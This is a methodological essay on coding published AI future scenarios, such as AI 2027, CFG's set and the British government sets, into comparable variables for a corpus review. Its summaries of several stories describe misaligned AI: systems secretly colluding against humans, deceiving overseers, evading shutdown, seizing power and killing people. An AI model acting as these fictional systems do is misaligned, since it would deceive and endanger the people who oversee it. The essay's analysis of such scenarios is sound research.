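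The listed rules also allow some odd combinations. In 84 of the 210, AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do a six-step task from an ordinary office job. Excluding this pair as well would leave 126 combinations. CFG may have excluded it without saying so, since it describes its judgments as heuristic and gives no total.

The rule about front-runners could exclude a more plausible future, in which a Chinese developer has a large lead. CFG reasoned that one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the US is less than a year ahead of China. That is true if the front-runner is American, but if it is Chinese, the US is behind, which also counts as less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule excludes a large Chinese lead unless there is a multilateral agreement. A coder could avoid this by recording "no" for a narrow US lead whenever China is ahead, but then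 a large Chinese lead and a large American lead would have the same code.

### From combinations to stories

CFG grouped the surviving combinations into about ten archetypes, each covering many combinations. Its typical case of US–China escalation has automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no international treaty. Of the 210 combinations, 24 have those three values. CFG wrote a separate story only if it judged that changing another variable, such as open weights or alignment, would make a real difference to the decisions policymakers faced.

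CFG then revised the stories after expert feedback. It had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of its 20 experts thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings, Hot War and Multipolar World. None of the nine parameters covers whether a war breaks out, so the grid cannot record this difference. The final set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with two endings each.

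CFG published some numbers for each scenario. For example, the largest AI training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, with growth slowing over time. These figures could be useful in a coded table, but they are not independent evidence about the scenarios, because CFG chose them to fit the narratives.

The public version, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, presents the five scenarios on only two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Özcan and colleagues caution that neither variable is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. This layout is close to the two-by-two format that the OECD used for a set in 2024. A two-by-two has four cells, usually with one story each. It is easy to remember and needs no exclusion rules, but it leaves no empty cells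 to investigate, and anything it overlooks lies on variables outside the grid. CFG's 512 combinations and the 15,625 possible sets of scores on the six British scales have the opposite problem, since nearly all are empty.

### From British scores to CFG's parameters

If the two sets measured the same things, a coder could convert one into the other and combine them. Four of the six British variables have at least a rough counterpart in the other set.

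| British variable | Nearest CFG parameters | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Useful agents; automated AI research | The British scenarios don't say how much faster research becomes |
| Distribution | Clear front-runner; narrow US lead; powerful open weights | One score covers three questions |
| Security | Guardrails; scalable alignment | One score covers both misuse and misalignment |
| Adoption | none | CFG dropped uptake as downstream |
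| Displacement | none | CFG dropped job losses as downstream |
| Cooperation | Escalating rivalry; multilateral agreement | Even a score of 5 falls short of CFG's agreement |

Transformation Economy has no clear front-runner under CFG's definition, because two American companies lead the market together, even though the scenario has the lowest possible score on distribution. Take-Off has the lowest score on security because its leading AI is misaligned, yet the same system is hard to trick into helping criminals. CFG's parameters would separate these facts, so Take-Off would be coded as having no scalable alignment but possibly adequate guardrails.

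The conversion also loses information. Augmented Growth scores 5 on cooperation and Transformation Economy scores 1, but CFG would record no multilateral agreement in either. Augmented Growth would not count as having one because its standards come from allies such as the EU and the Five Eyes countries, and compliance is partial. CFG also has no parameter for whether AI helps workers or replaces them, so the conversion drops the clearest contrast between the two scenarios.

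Slow Burn and Open Frontier may not fit into CFG's reduced grid. In both, AI accelerates AI research without fully automating it, and nobody has found an alignment method that would work on superhuman systems. If the acceleration is less than threefold, both scenarios fall into a combination that CFG excluded on the grounds that misalignment matters less when AI is less capable. But in Open Frontier, rogue AI systems still gather resources and evade shutdown even though progress slows. Adopting CFG's rules would therefore commit a coder to one view of how dangerous moderately capable AI could be before the coder had read any scenarios.

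### From CFG's stories to British scores

Converting in the other direction means reading CFG's narratives and scoring them on the British scales. The table gives a trial coding of four endings, with a question mark where the story has too little detail to support a score.

| CFG ending | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Closest British scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
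| A Bright Winter (Plateau) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Slow Burn |
| Decentralised Mayhem (Plateau) | 1 | 5 | 2 | ? | ? | 2 | Open Frontier |
| The Agent Economy (Big AI) | 3 | 1 | ? | 5 | 4 | ? | Transformation Economy |
| Licensed Utopia (Diplomacy) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | none |

Some of these scores are debatable. In A Bright Winter, AI agents still lose track of long tasks and make basic errors, which arguably puts them below the bottom of the 2026 capability scale. Decentralised Mayhem is mostly about hackers using an open-weight model and barely covers jobs.

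The Agent Economy and Transformation Economy match on all four variables that a coder can score, but growth accelerates in The Agent Economy and falls in Transformation Economy. The main reason is probably where each story is set. CFG's scenario follows the United States, home of the companies that own the AI. The British office's scenario follows a country that pays to use it, and much of the profit therefore goes abroad, while rising unemployment cuts spending at home. A variable for the country each story follows would distinguish the two scenarios, but neither project has one.

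Licensed Utopia has no counterpart among the British scenarios. In this scenario by Özcan and colleagues, superhuman AI stays under control because researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems and then find a reliable way to align them. Dozens of countries, including the US and China, sign a treaty that lets a few licensed companies build the most advanced models. Take-Off is the only 2026 British scenario with a capability score of 5, and it scores 1 on both security and cooperation.

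However, Licensed Utopia ends in 2032, while the British scores describe 2030. Researchers solve the main alignment problem by mid-2030, but countries don't sign the treaty until late 2031. In 2030 the best models run only in a few highly secure data centres, and consumers pay a great deal for limited access. A coder who scored the story as of 2030 would give lower scores for cooperation and probably for adoption. Before comparing the sets, coders would need to agree whether to score a story at a fixed date or at its end.

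Some of CFG's stories depend on factors that neither set of variables covers. In Silicon Blackmail, the other ending of Big AI, three American companies threaten to withdraw their services from Europe, and the EU weakens its planned data rules. The British distribution score would show that a few companies dominate the market, as they also do in The Agent Economy, but not that they can overrule elected governments in Silicon Blackmail.

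## Defining and coding the main variables

The British and CFG teams defined variables for scenarios they were writing themselves. A corpus by many authors needs definitions that also work on texts written without set variables in mind. The codebook below covers the five main variables and includes decision rules for borderline passages, where careful coders are most likely to disagree.

| Variable | Working definition | Values | Decision rule |
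|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Year in which AI can first do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level | before 2030; 2030–2049; 2050 or later; not reached | Use the date in the story and the capability it describes, not a label such as "AGI" |
| Takeoff speed | Time from that milestone to AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | under one year; one to ten years; over ten years; does not happen | Measure between the two events and ignore adjectives such as "gradual" |
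| Polarity | Number of actors at the end of the story that nobody else can overrule | one; several; nobody | Count an AI system only if it pursues goals of its own; otherwise count whoever commands it |
| Alignment outcome | Whether the most capable AI at the end of the story acts as its developers or users intend | as intended; not as intended | Go by what the narrator reveals, not by what the characters believe |
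| Governance | Whether rules on advanced AI constrain its developers at the end of the story | no rules; rules without effect; effective rules | Find a passage where a rule changes what developers do, in the direction the rule-makers wanted |

A branching story gets one row for each ending. For every value, the coder notes the supporting passage so that a second person can dispute the reading without searching the whole text.

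These values give 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 288 configurations. A takeoff begins at the timeline milestone, so the 54 configurations that combine "not reached" with a takeoff are impossible by definition, and 234 remain.

### Timeline

A story can contain several dates that might be coded as the arrival of powerful AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In the ending where the company keeps racing its rivals, it has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November, and an AI much better than any human at every cognitive task in December. In July, it announces that it has achieved AGI.

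The codebook's milestone fits July best, because OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain's announcement of AGI would not be enough without that description, since a company may have reasons to claim AGI early. Another coder might prefer October, when a newspaper reports that a newer model could automate most white-collar jobs. Both months fall in the wide "before 2030" band, so this disagreement would not change how the story is coded.

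The date in the story can also differ from the author's estimate. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, 10 per cent in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2030, the first year by which the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent.

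Lifland's median estimate for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out, and an update in July 2025 pushed the forecast's median back by another year and a half. Entering these estimates in the timeline column would move *AI 2027* from "before 2030" to "2030–2049" even though the story's events had not changed. The estimate belongs in a separate column, with the date on which the author made it.

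That second date is necessary because estimates can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median estimate for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. They also note that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

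A text is harder to code when it dates something other than capability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. The timeline value is "not stated", since "decades" describes how long adoption takes rather than when AI could first do most cognitive work.

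### Takeoff speed

Three well-known definitions of takeoff speed measure different things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the clock time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff concerns continuity. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, AI would have a large effect on the economy before it had an overwhelming one, although both could come soon.

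Tom Davidson's 2023 model simulates how investment, better chips, better algorithms and the partial automation of research reinforce each other. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them.

These definitions give different results for the race ending of *AI 2027*. Superintelligence arrives five months after the AGI announcement, which Bostrom would call moderate but many readers would call extremely fast. Christiano's test requires figures for world output, but the story gives none and only describes growth in 2028 as "stratospheric." Davidson's requires the share of tasks that AI could perform, which the story also omits.

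A coder could still ask whether capabilities jump or rise gradually. OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's algorithmic research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Each system helps to build the next, and no single discovery takes AI from ordinary to superhuman. Sarma and colleagues observe that the scenario may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. "Gradual" reasonably describes the steps, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that governments had years to react.

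The codebook uses clock time because stories give dates more often than figures for output. A supplementary column records whether capabilities jump, but it does not add to the number of configurations.

Clock time depends heavily on which event marks the start of takeoff. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down its most dangerous system and reaches superintelligence in April 2028. If takeoff starts with the superhuman coder in March 2027, it lasts nine months in the race ending and thirteen in the slowdown ending, so the two endings fall on opposite sides of the one-year boundary. If it starts in July, it lasts five months and nine months, so both endings fall under one year and get the same value.

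The rule about adjectives is mainly for texts like *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that humans could permanently lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even without a sudden jump in capabilities or AI systems working together to seize power. "Gradual" describes the loss of human influence, not the time between human-level and superhuman AI.

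Sarma and colleagues likewise treat the speed of capability gains and the speed of social transformation as separate sources of disagreement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that technological progress is uninterrupted. But uninterrupted progress can happen at any speed, so a coder should record "no jump" in the supplementary column and "not stated" for takeoff speed.

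### Polarity

The number of actors coded as holding power depends on what the coder counts and when. In late 2025, OpenBrain has several competitors three to nine months behind it. By August 2027, the contest is mostly between two states, the US and China, each backing a leading developer. In the race ending, an American AI and a Chinese AI have secretly agreed by 2028 to support each other against humans. In 2029, the two countries replace both with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which serves the goals of its AI predecessors and has no rival.

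A coder could record "several" or "one" for this story, depending on which point in it they code. The codebook's rule is to code the end of the story, which gives "one". AI systems count here because they pursue their own goals and humans can no longer overrule them.

Coders also need a rule for counting copies of a system. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of one model, Agent-5, with a shared memory. The copies pursue a common goal and act together, so they count as one actor. Copies that developed conflicting goals would count separately.

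The slowdown ending is less clear. An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty executives and officials commands the American AI, and by 2030 countries are joining a world government under obvious US control. A body that makes decisions jointly counts as one actor, so the value is "one". However, the Chinese AI has secretly secured a binding claim to some of the resources in space, so a coder could argue that it remains a second power.

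In Silicon Blackmail, an ending by Özcan and colleagues, three AI companies can overrule elected governments, so counting whoever holds formal authority would miss the point of the story. The value is "several" because the companies are separate actors. But they coordinate their response to European data rules, so a coder who thought they always acted together could record "one".

### Alignment outcome

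An AI system can do what its developers intend even if no one is able to stop it, and a misaligned system can be safely contained. In either case, people may end up better or worse off. The table therefore codes alignment, control and the outcome for people separately for the systems in four stories.

| System | Acts as intended? | Can humans stop or correct it? | Good outcome for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
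| Safer-1, an early replacement model in the slowdown ending | no | yes, because they can read its reasoning | not yet known |
| Safer-4, the superintelligence in the slowdown ending | yes | doubtful | mostly |
| Consensus-1 in the race ending | no | no | no, it kills almost everyone |
| AI systems in *Gradual Disempowerment* | not stated | less and less | no |
| AI agents in Silicon Blackmail | yes, apart from errors | yes | mixed |

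The main alignment column uses only the question about intent, because "alignment" would otherwise just mean that a scenario ends well. The answers about control and outcome go in supplementary columns. Silicon Blackmail therefore counts as aligned, even though its companies use obedient AI to weaken democratic government.

A keyword search for "misaligned" would produce the wrong value for *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its section titles include "Misaligned Economy" and "Misaligned States", but the paper defines alignment as how far a system, including a whole society as well as an AI, satisfies what humans want. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Workers in the US have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI replaces workers, most of that income would no longer go to them by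 default. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

The outcome does not require AI systems to disobey. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent it. They do not say whether designers will succeed in aligning them, so the code for this variable is "not stated".

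The paper also describes two degrees of disempowerment, which matter for the outcome column. People in relative disempowerment lose their influence over the economy but may stay wealthy, while those in absolute disempowerment struggle to meet basic needs. Chin's flowchart of gradual loss of control, which is based on the paper, shows absolute disempowerment, with people out of work and unable to afford what they need to survive. A coder who relied on the flowchart would miss relative disempowerment.

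The rule about the narrator exists because many plots involve deception. In the race ending, most people believe by 2029 that researchers have solved alignment, but the narrator reveals that Consensus-1 is only waiting until a betrayal is sure to succeed.

A story is also harder to code when it contains both aligned and misaligned systems. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 follows its American developers' intentions, while its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, gives no weight to China's interests. The definition refers to the most capable AI, which here is Safer-4, so the value is "as intended".

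### Governance

The codebook records the effects of government oversight as well as whether it exists, because a government can pass a law that changes nothing. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The White House responds by creating the Oversight Committee, in which officials and company leaders manage OpenBrain together. Both of the scenario's endings start from this committee, so they would have the same value on a variable that recorded only whether oversight existed. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down. In the other, it lets the work continue and later welcomes the plans of Agent-4's misaligned successor.

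The race ending also has a treaty. The US and China agree to stop their arms buildup and replace their AIs with Consensus-1, and both comply. The treaty changes behaviour, but the AIs designed it for their own benefit. This is why the decision rule requires a change in the direction the rule-makers wanted. The race ending gets the value "rules without effect", though a coder who thought compliance was enough would disagree.

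In Silicon Blackmail, by Özcan and colleagues, several American states propose audits of AI used for hiring and lending. The companies threaten to stop operating there, and no state wants to be the only one to lose their services. Elections continue and legislatures keep their formal powers, but officials are careful not to provoke the companies, so they write many regulations that do little to constrain them.

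Licensed Utopia, another of their endings, has effective rules. The licensed companies must use standard alignment techniques, accept on-site inspections and pay a 25 per cent AI tax. Treaty countries decide when to raise the limit on capabilities. A country outside the treaty still tries to steal a model, and two researchers reveal important algorithmic insights under blackmail. The system is still effective despite this one breach, particularly since the treaty countries respond by suspending new licences and tightening security.

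Policies that an author recommends do not count, because they are not events in the scenario. *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, mixes a forecast with advice to governments. Its proposals for making society more resilient are not evidence that effective rules exist in the future it describes.

### Missing, mixed and changing values

Some passages will not fit a single value, and the coder needs a way to record why.

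- "Not stated" means that the text does not give enough information to choose a value.
- "Mixed" means that different values apply at the same time and the decision rule does not choose between them. The slowdown ending would be mixed on alignment if Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 were equally capable.
- "Changes over time" means that the value shifts during the story. The coder records the sequence, such as "several, then one" for polarity in the race ending, and uses the last value in the coded table.

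A single catch-all label, such as Chin's "variable", would not let readers tell whether several answers are possible, the answer changes during the scenario, or there is too little evidence to choose one.

Leaving the cell blank is worse, because a reader or a computer program may treat the blank as "no", which can be a serious error. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, gives no value for timeline, takeoff speed or alignment. If its polarity is "nobody" and its governance is "rules without effect", it fits 24 configurations (three date bands × four takeoff values × two alignment values). Its timeline can't be "not reached", because its argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in nearly all cognitive work.

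If a program read the three blanks as "no", it would code the paper as describing a future where AI never reaches the milestone, no takeoff happens and the most capable AI is misaligned. That future contradicts the paper's central premise. The program might also hide a gap, because it would fill a cell that no author in this small corpus had described.

A blank should mean only that nobody has coded the variable yet. To code a scenario as "no rules", a coder needs a passage showing that rules are absent, just as they need a passage showing that rules work to code it as "effective rules".

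### Coding five narratives

The table below applies the codebook to *Gradual Disempowerment*, *AI as Normal Technology*, Silicon Blackmail and both endings of *AI 2027*. Each value appears with the passage that supports it, and a dagger (†) marks values that a second coder could reasonably dispute.

| Narrative | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Polarity | Alignment outcome | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
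| *AI 2027*, race ending | before 2030: OpenBrain announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, July 2027 | under one year: superintelligence in December 2027 | one: Consensus-1 has no rival, 2029 | not as intended: Consensus-1 betrays and kills humans, 2030 | rules without effect†: it easily gets permission to expand into human areas, 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | before 2030: same passage | under one year†: Safer-4 arrives, April 2028 | one†: world government under US control, 2030 | as intended†: Safer-4 tells DeepCent-2 that its alignment training succeeded, July 2028 | effective rules†: the committee votes to slow down, then must approve changes to the AI's goals |
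| *Gradual Disempowerment* | not stated: AI competes with humans in nearly all cognitive fields, with no date | not stated: the argument needs no sudden jump | nobody†: power passes to AI systems throughout society | not stated: aligning individual systems is "not sufficient" | rules without effect†: companies use their wealth to shape policy |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | not stated†: the discussion of adoption over decades | does not happen: the case against sudden superintelligence | nobody†: people and organisations keep control of AI | as intended†: the discussion of ordinary methods for controlling AI | effective rules†: safety regulation slows adoption in high-risk fields |
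| Silicon Blackmail | not reached†: AI agents still need human oversight | does not happen: no superhuman AI by 2029 | several†: three companies make the EU retreat | as intended: agents pursue goals that people set | rules without effect: officials avoid rules that would provoke the companies |

Thirteen of the 25 values are contestable. Four of these are in the slowdown ending, even though it gives exact dates and describes events in detail. The developers in that ending are not sure that Safer-4 is aligned, partly because AI systems wrote most of the safety case. The alignment value is based on a private exchange between two AIs, in which Safer-4 has little reason to pretend to be loyal to humans. The governance value is contestable because the committee includes executives from the company it is supposed to restrain, so a strict coder might call its decisions company policy instead of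 rules.

*AI as Normal Technology* also has four, mainly because it makes an argument and describes few events. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single AGI milestone is a useful idea, so a coder could justify "not reached" instead of "not stated". They expect people to control AI with familiar methods such as audits and monitoring, but successful control does not prove that the AI itself acts as intended. A coder who required direct evidence of intent would code alignment as "not stated".

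The dispute over polarity in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from the word "systems". Kulveit and colleagues describe AI taking over decisions in markets, media and government, but they don't identify a small number of AIs in command. A coder who treated those AIs as distinct actors beyond human control could choose "several". For governance, they say that AI currently faces few of the restrictions that apply to human labour, which might support "no rules". They also expect companies to influence regulation, which makes "rules without effect" a slightly better fit.

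Coding the timeline of Silicon Blackmail requires distinguishing what AI can do from what it does. By mid-2027, AI agents complete complex projects lasting several weeks with minimal human help. A coder might count this as reaching the milestone, although Özcan and colleagues assume throughout that the agents are too unreliable to work without people. In The Agent Economy, which branches from the same events, AI performs an estimated 40 per cent of cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. This is less than "most", but it measures adoption, and AI may be capable of more work than companies have given it.

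## Choosing which published scenarios to include

Five narratives are enough to test a codebook, but not to show what the wider literature has left out. To find those gaps, a coder needs a representative corpus and a record of how they searched for texts, which ones they rejected and what they counted as one scenario. Each of these choices can affect which cells are empty, even before coding begins.

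### A documented search

The coder starts by defining the population, meaning all the texts that the corpus should represent. "AI scenarios" is too vague a definition. The library organisations ARL and CNI (2024), for example, produced a set of AI scenarios looking ahead to 2035. That set would suit a study of research institutions but might not suit a study of who ends up with decisive power, since a story about libraries could easily leave that unresolved. For the five main variables, a workable population is English-language texts published since 2015 that describe how AI might develop and how that would affect society as a whole.

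*Scenarios in Computing Research*, the systematic review of 59 papers, is a good model for the search. The review checked ten years of titles and abstracts in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for twelve phrases, such as "scenario building" and "speculative fiction". It added four papers by hand from a conference the library did not yet include, and counted every exclusion.

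| Stage | Removed | Reasons | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | – | 555 |
| Titles and abstracts | 436 | 183 not about scenario building; 167 not full research articles; 76 not about an emerging technology; 10 other | 119 |
| Full texts | 60 | 28 not about scenario building; 24 not about an emerging technology; 7 about refining a design; 1 not in English | 59 |

Two researchers screened the first 200 abstracts in rounds of 50, until they agreed on almost all of them. One researcher then screened the remaining 355 alone.

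The counts show roughly how much each rule removed. For example, the length rule excluded 167 shorter pieces, many of them extended abstracts that would otherwise have been relevant. The researchers also published their coding documents because they recognised that other people might have chosen different papers.

The search terms matter as much as the inclusion rules. Of the 59 papers, 33 mainly used the term "speculative design" and only two used "scenario building", so a search for "scenario building" alone would have missed nearly all of them. AI scenarios are similarly hard to find with one term because they are also called vignettes, pathways, possible futures and future histories.

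Copying the review's other rules would not work. Requiring a full research article would exclude *AI 2027*, which is a website, and the British government's reports. The review also excluded two papers about fictional technologies, such as one for manipulating time. Applied literally to AI, that rule would remove every story about superintelligence. A search for AI scenarios has to cover organisations' websites, reference lists and existing collections, and these rules would suit what it finds:

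- The text describes how a future comes about, and not only what it looks like.
- Anyone can read a fixed, dated version.
- The text supports a value on at least two of the five main variables.
- The coder doesn't reject a text for seeming implausible.

The third rule's effect depends on the minimum number of variables chosen. *Gradual Disempowerment* can be coded only on polarity and governance, so a minimum of three would exclude it and tilt the corpus towards stories with exact dates and named companies. The fourth rule is needed because if a coder excludes strange futures, those futures will later look like gaps in the published scenarios.

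### What counts as one scenario

*AI 2027* is one document with two endings. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) set is one publication with five scenarios and ten endings. With the two British editions, which have five scenarios each, and *AI as Normal Technology*, the total is five documents, 17 scenarios or 23 endings, depending on the unit counted. CFG's share is 20 per cent by document, 29 per cent by scenario and 43 per cent by ending.

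The codebook gives each ending its own row, but endings of the same scenario share everything before the split. Both endings of *AI 2027* have the same timeline value, so counting rows would count one date twice. CFG also reused opening material across scenarios, up to the event that set them apart. To avoid double counting, the coder can label each row with its document and shared opening, then count the timeline once per opening.

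Authors may also take some of their endings more seriously than others. The *AI 2027* team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from similar premises. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats only the race ending as realistic and calls the slowdown "an exercise in hope". Both endings still belong in the corpus, and a column for the author's confidence can record the difference.

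It is sensible to add a row for a revised edition only if the events change. The note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains the date in the title but doesn't change the story, so it adds no row. The British edition of 2026 has new stories, so it adds five rows. Keeping only the latest edition would remove Unpredictable Advanced AI and leave a gap that the 2023 edition had roughly filled.

Spin-offs also get their own rows. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a new story about OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, with two American rivals only one month behind it, much closer than in the original.

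### What the published literature leaves out

A search in English can't show how much it misses in other languages. *Scenarios in Computing Research* excluded only one paper for its language, but all its search phrases were English. The think tanks that write many AI scenarios also draw on people from a narrow group of countries. Centre for Future Generations is European and looked for reviewers from varied places, yet the 13 people it lists with outside affiliations are all at American, British or Canadian organisations. It also thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group, for contributing experts. A second search in Chinese would probably be the most useful addition to an English corpus, since many of the scenarios depend on what China's government and companies do.

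Authors often choose scenarios for their tone or their usefulness as warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* says that stories warning of dystopia are plentiful and positive visions are "in short supply", but this is an impression, without a count, from an organisation that wants to encourage hopeful stories. Authors who explain their choices provide better evidence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota for the Canadian think tank CIGI, selected five scenarios partly because they illustrated neglected risks. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, and said that this was not because they were unlikely. By contrast, *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI*, a forum post by elteerkers (2025), announced a pair of futures meant to widen the discussion.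 A column for each text's purpose, such as forecasting, warning, inspiring or testing policy, would let a reader check whether bad outcomes come mainly from texts written as warnings.

Policy scenarios tend to have short time horizons. The scenarios in both British editions and in Cass-Beggs and da Mota extend to 2030, and CFG's stories end by 2032. If every scenario in a corpus ended by 2032, none could show AI reaching the timeline milestone in 2050 or later, or a takeoff lasting more than ten years. That would exclude 108 of the codebook's 234 possible configurations. The value "not reached" would also mean only "not reached by 2032". Recording the last year of each story lets the coder distinguish futures that authors passed over from futures that their stories ended too early to include.

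Many scenarios are never written up. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the organisation has run its four-hour role-playing exercise more than 30 times. Players start in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not others, and a few runs escalate to a world war. A coder can't turn this summary into rows, because it doesn't give the combination of outcomes in each run. The best option is to list the exercises as known but uncoded.

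Even a published report may not show what participants imagined. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report follows a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people share what they heard but not reveal who said it. The scenarios in the report come from a background paper that the organisers sent out beforehand, so they show what the organisers considered worth discussing. The participants' own ideas appear only in summary.

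Fiction is hard to exclude because it is hard to define. *AI 2027* features invented companies, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. In *Telling Stories*, Calo, Friedman and colleagues collected 19 short stories about AI for an audience that includes policymakers and technologists. A rule that admits any text written to explore the future of AI would include both, but not films made mainly to entertain. Stories about love, identity and trust would probably leave many of the five variables "not stated". But their writers come from countries including Brazil, Chile, China, India, Rwanda and Sri Lanka, most of which have few authors in the think-tank literature. The review can include these writers by coding fiction as a separate group and reporting coverage with and without it.

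### When similar scenarios are not independent

Humans lose control of superintelligent AI in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In CFG's Loss of Control ending, AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032. Rogue ASI, one of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's five scenarios, describes one or more superintelligent systems that nobody can control. The people involved had been reading and commenting on each other's work, so these three organisations on two continents did not reach the same conclusion independently.

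CFG's expert reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The acknowledgements for *AI 2027* name Daan Juijn, who wrote a set of narratives with Özcan and two others. Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis appears on both lists. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also reviewed CFG's scenarios, and their report cites CFG and *AI 2027* as examples.

The organisations could also discuss their work regularly through the AI Scenarios Network. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes the network, founded in July 2024, as a group of more than 30 researchers from different organisations. CFG took part in its meetings, where members criticised each other's scenarios.

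The two projects also share some numbers. CFG generally used the *AI 2027* projections of available computing power as an upper limit on its largest training runs, and it checked its growth rates against the *AI 2027* figure of a factor of 3.4 a year. If a coder found that the two projects broadly agreed about the growth of training runs, that agreement would not be independent confirmation.

Contact between authors doesn't always make their scenarios more alike. CFG's reviewers prompted it to add the Multipolar World ending, and CFG's Plateau scenario, in which AI runs into technical limits, contradicts the central premise of *AI 2027*. A coder therefore has to judge dependence separately for each variable. The two projects' figures for computing power are clearly linked, but there is much less reason to think that CFG took its range of outcomes from *AI 2027*.

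More texts that depend on earlier scenarios may appear, because the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*. Any scenario written for that prize would be a response to *AI 2027*, even if it reached the opposite conclusion.

### Grouping and weighting

Grouping by author network means treating linked texts as one group when counting support for an idea. The coder has to decide how strong a link must be. A strict rule would join two texts if they share an author or publisher, or if one continues the other or takes numbers from it. This puts *AI 2027*, its 2026 spin-off and the CFG set in one group. A looser rule that also counts named reviewers would add Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report.

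The looser rule can group too many works together. The acknowledgements for *AI 2027* name dozens of people, including Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, so a group based on reviewers could contain both a scenario and an essay by someone who rejects it. Shared training is an even weaker link. BlueDot Impact's event page *Navigating AI Futures* mentions that two of the CFG authors had taken part in its AI governance course, one as a facilitator. That is not enough reason to treat their work as dependent on the work of everyone else from the course.

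After grouping the documents, the coder can give each group the same total weight, divide that weight among the group's documents, and then divide each document's share among its endings. The table compares this method with two simpler ones for the five publications counted earlier. It uses the strict rule, so *AI 2027* and CFG form one group, the British editions another, and *AI as Normal Technology* a third.

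| Publication | Each ending counts equally | Each document counts equally | Each group counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2 endings) | 9% | 20% | 17% |
| CFG set (10 endings) | 43% | 20% | 17% |
| British set, 2023 (5 scenarios) | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| British set, 2026 (5 scenarios) | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | 4% | 20% | 33% |

None of these columns is the correct one. Weighting groups equally stops a productive network from dominating the corpus, but it also gives a single essay as much weight as ten British scenarios, mainly because its authors worked separately from the other groups. The choice of weights matters little for a finding that holds under all three methods, but a finding that holds only when every ending counts equally may mainly reflect CFG's scenarios.

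Weighting scenarios changes averages and shares but not coverage, because a scenario with a tiny weight still occupies its cell. Recording how many groups have a scenario in each cell is more useful for coverage. Two endings from separate groups are better evidence of wide interest in a configuration than six endings from one group.

### Existing collections

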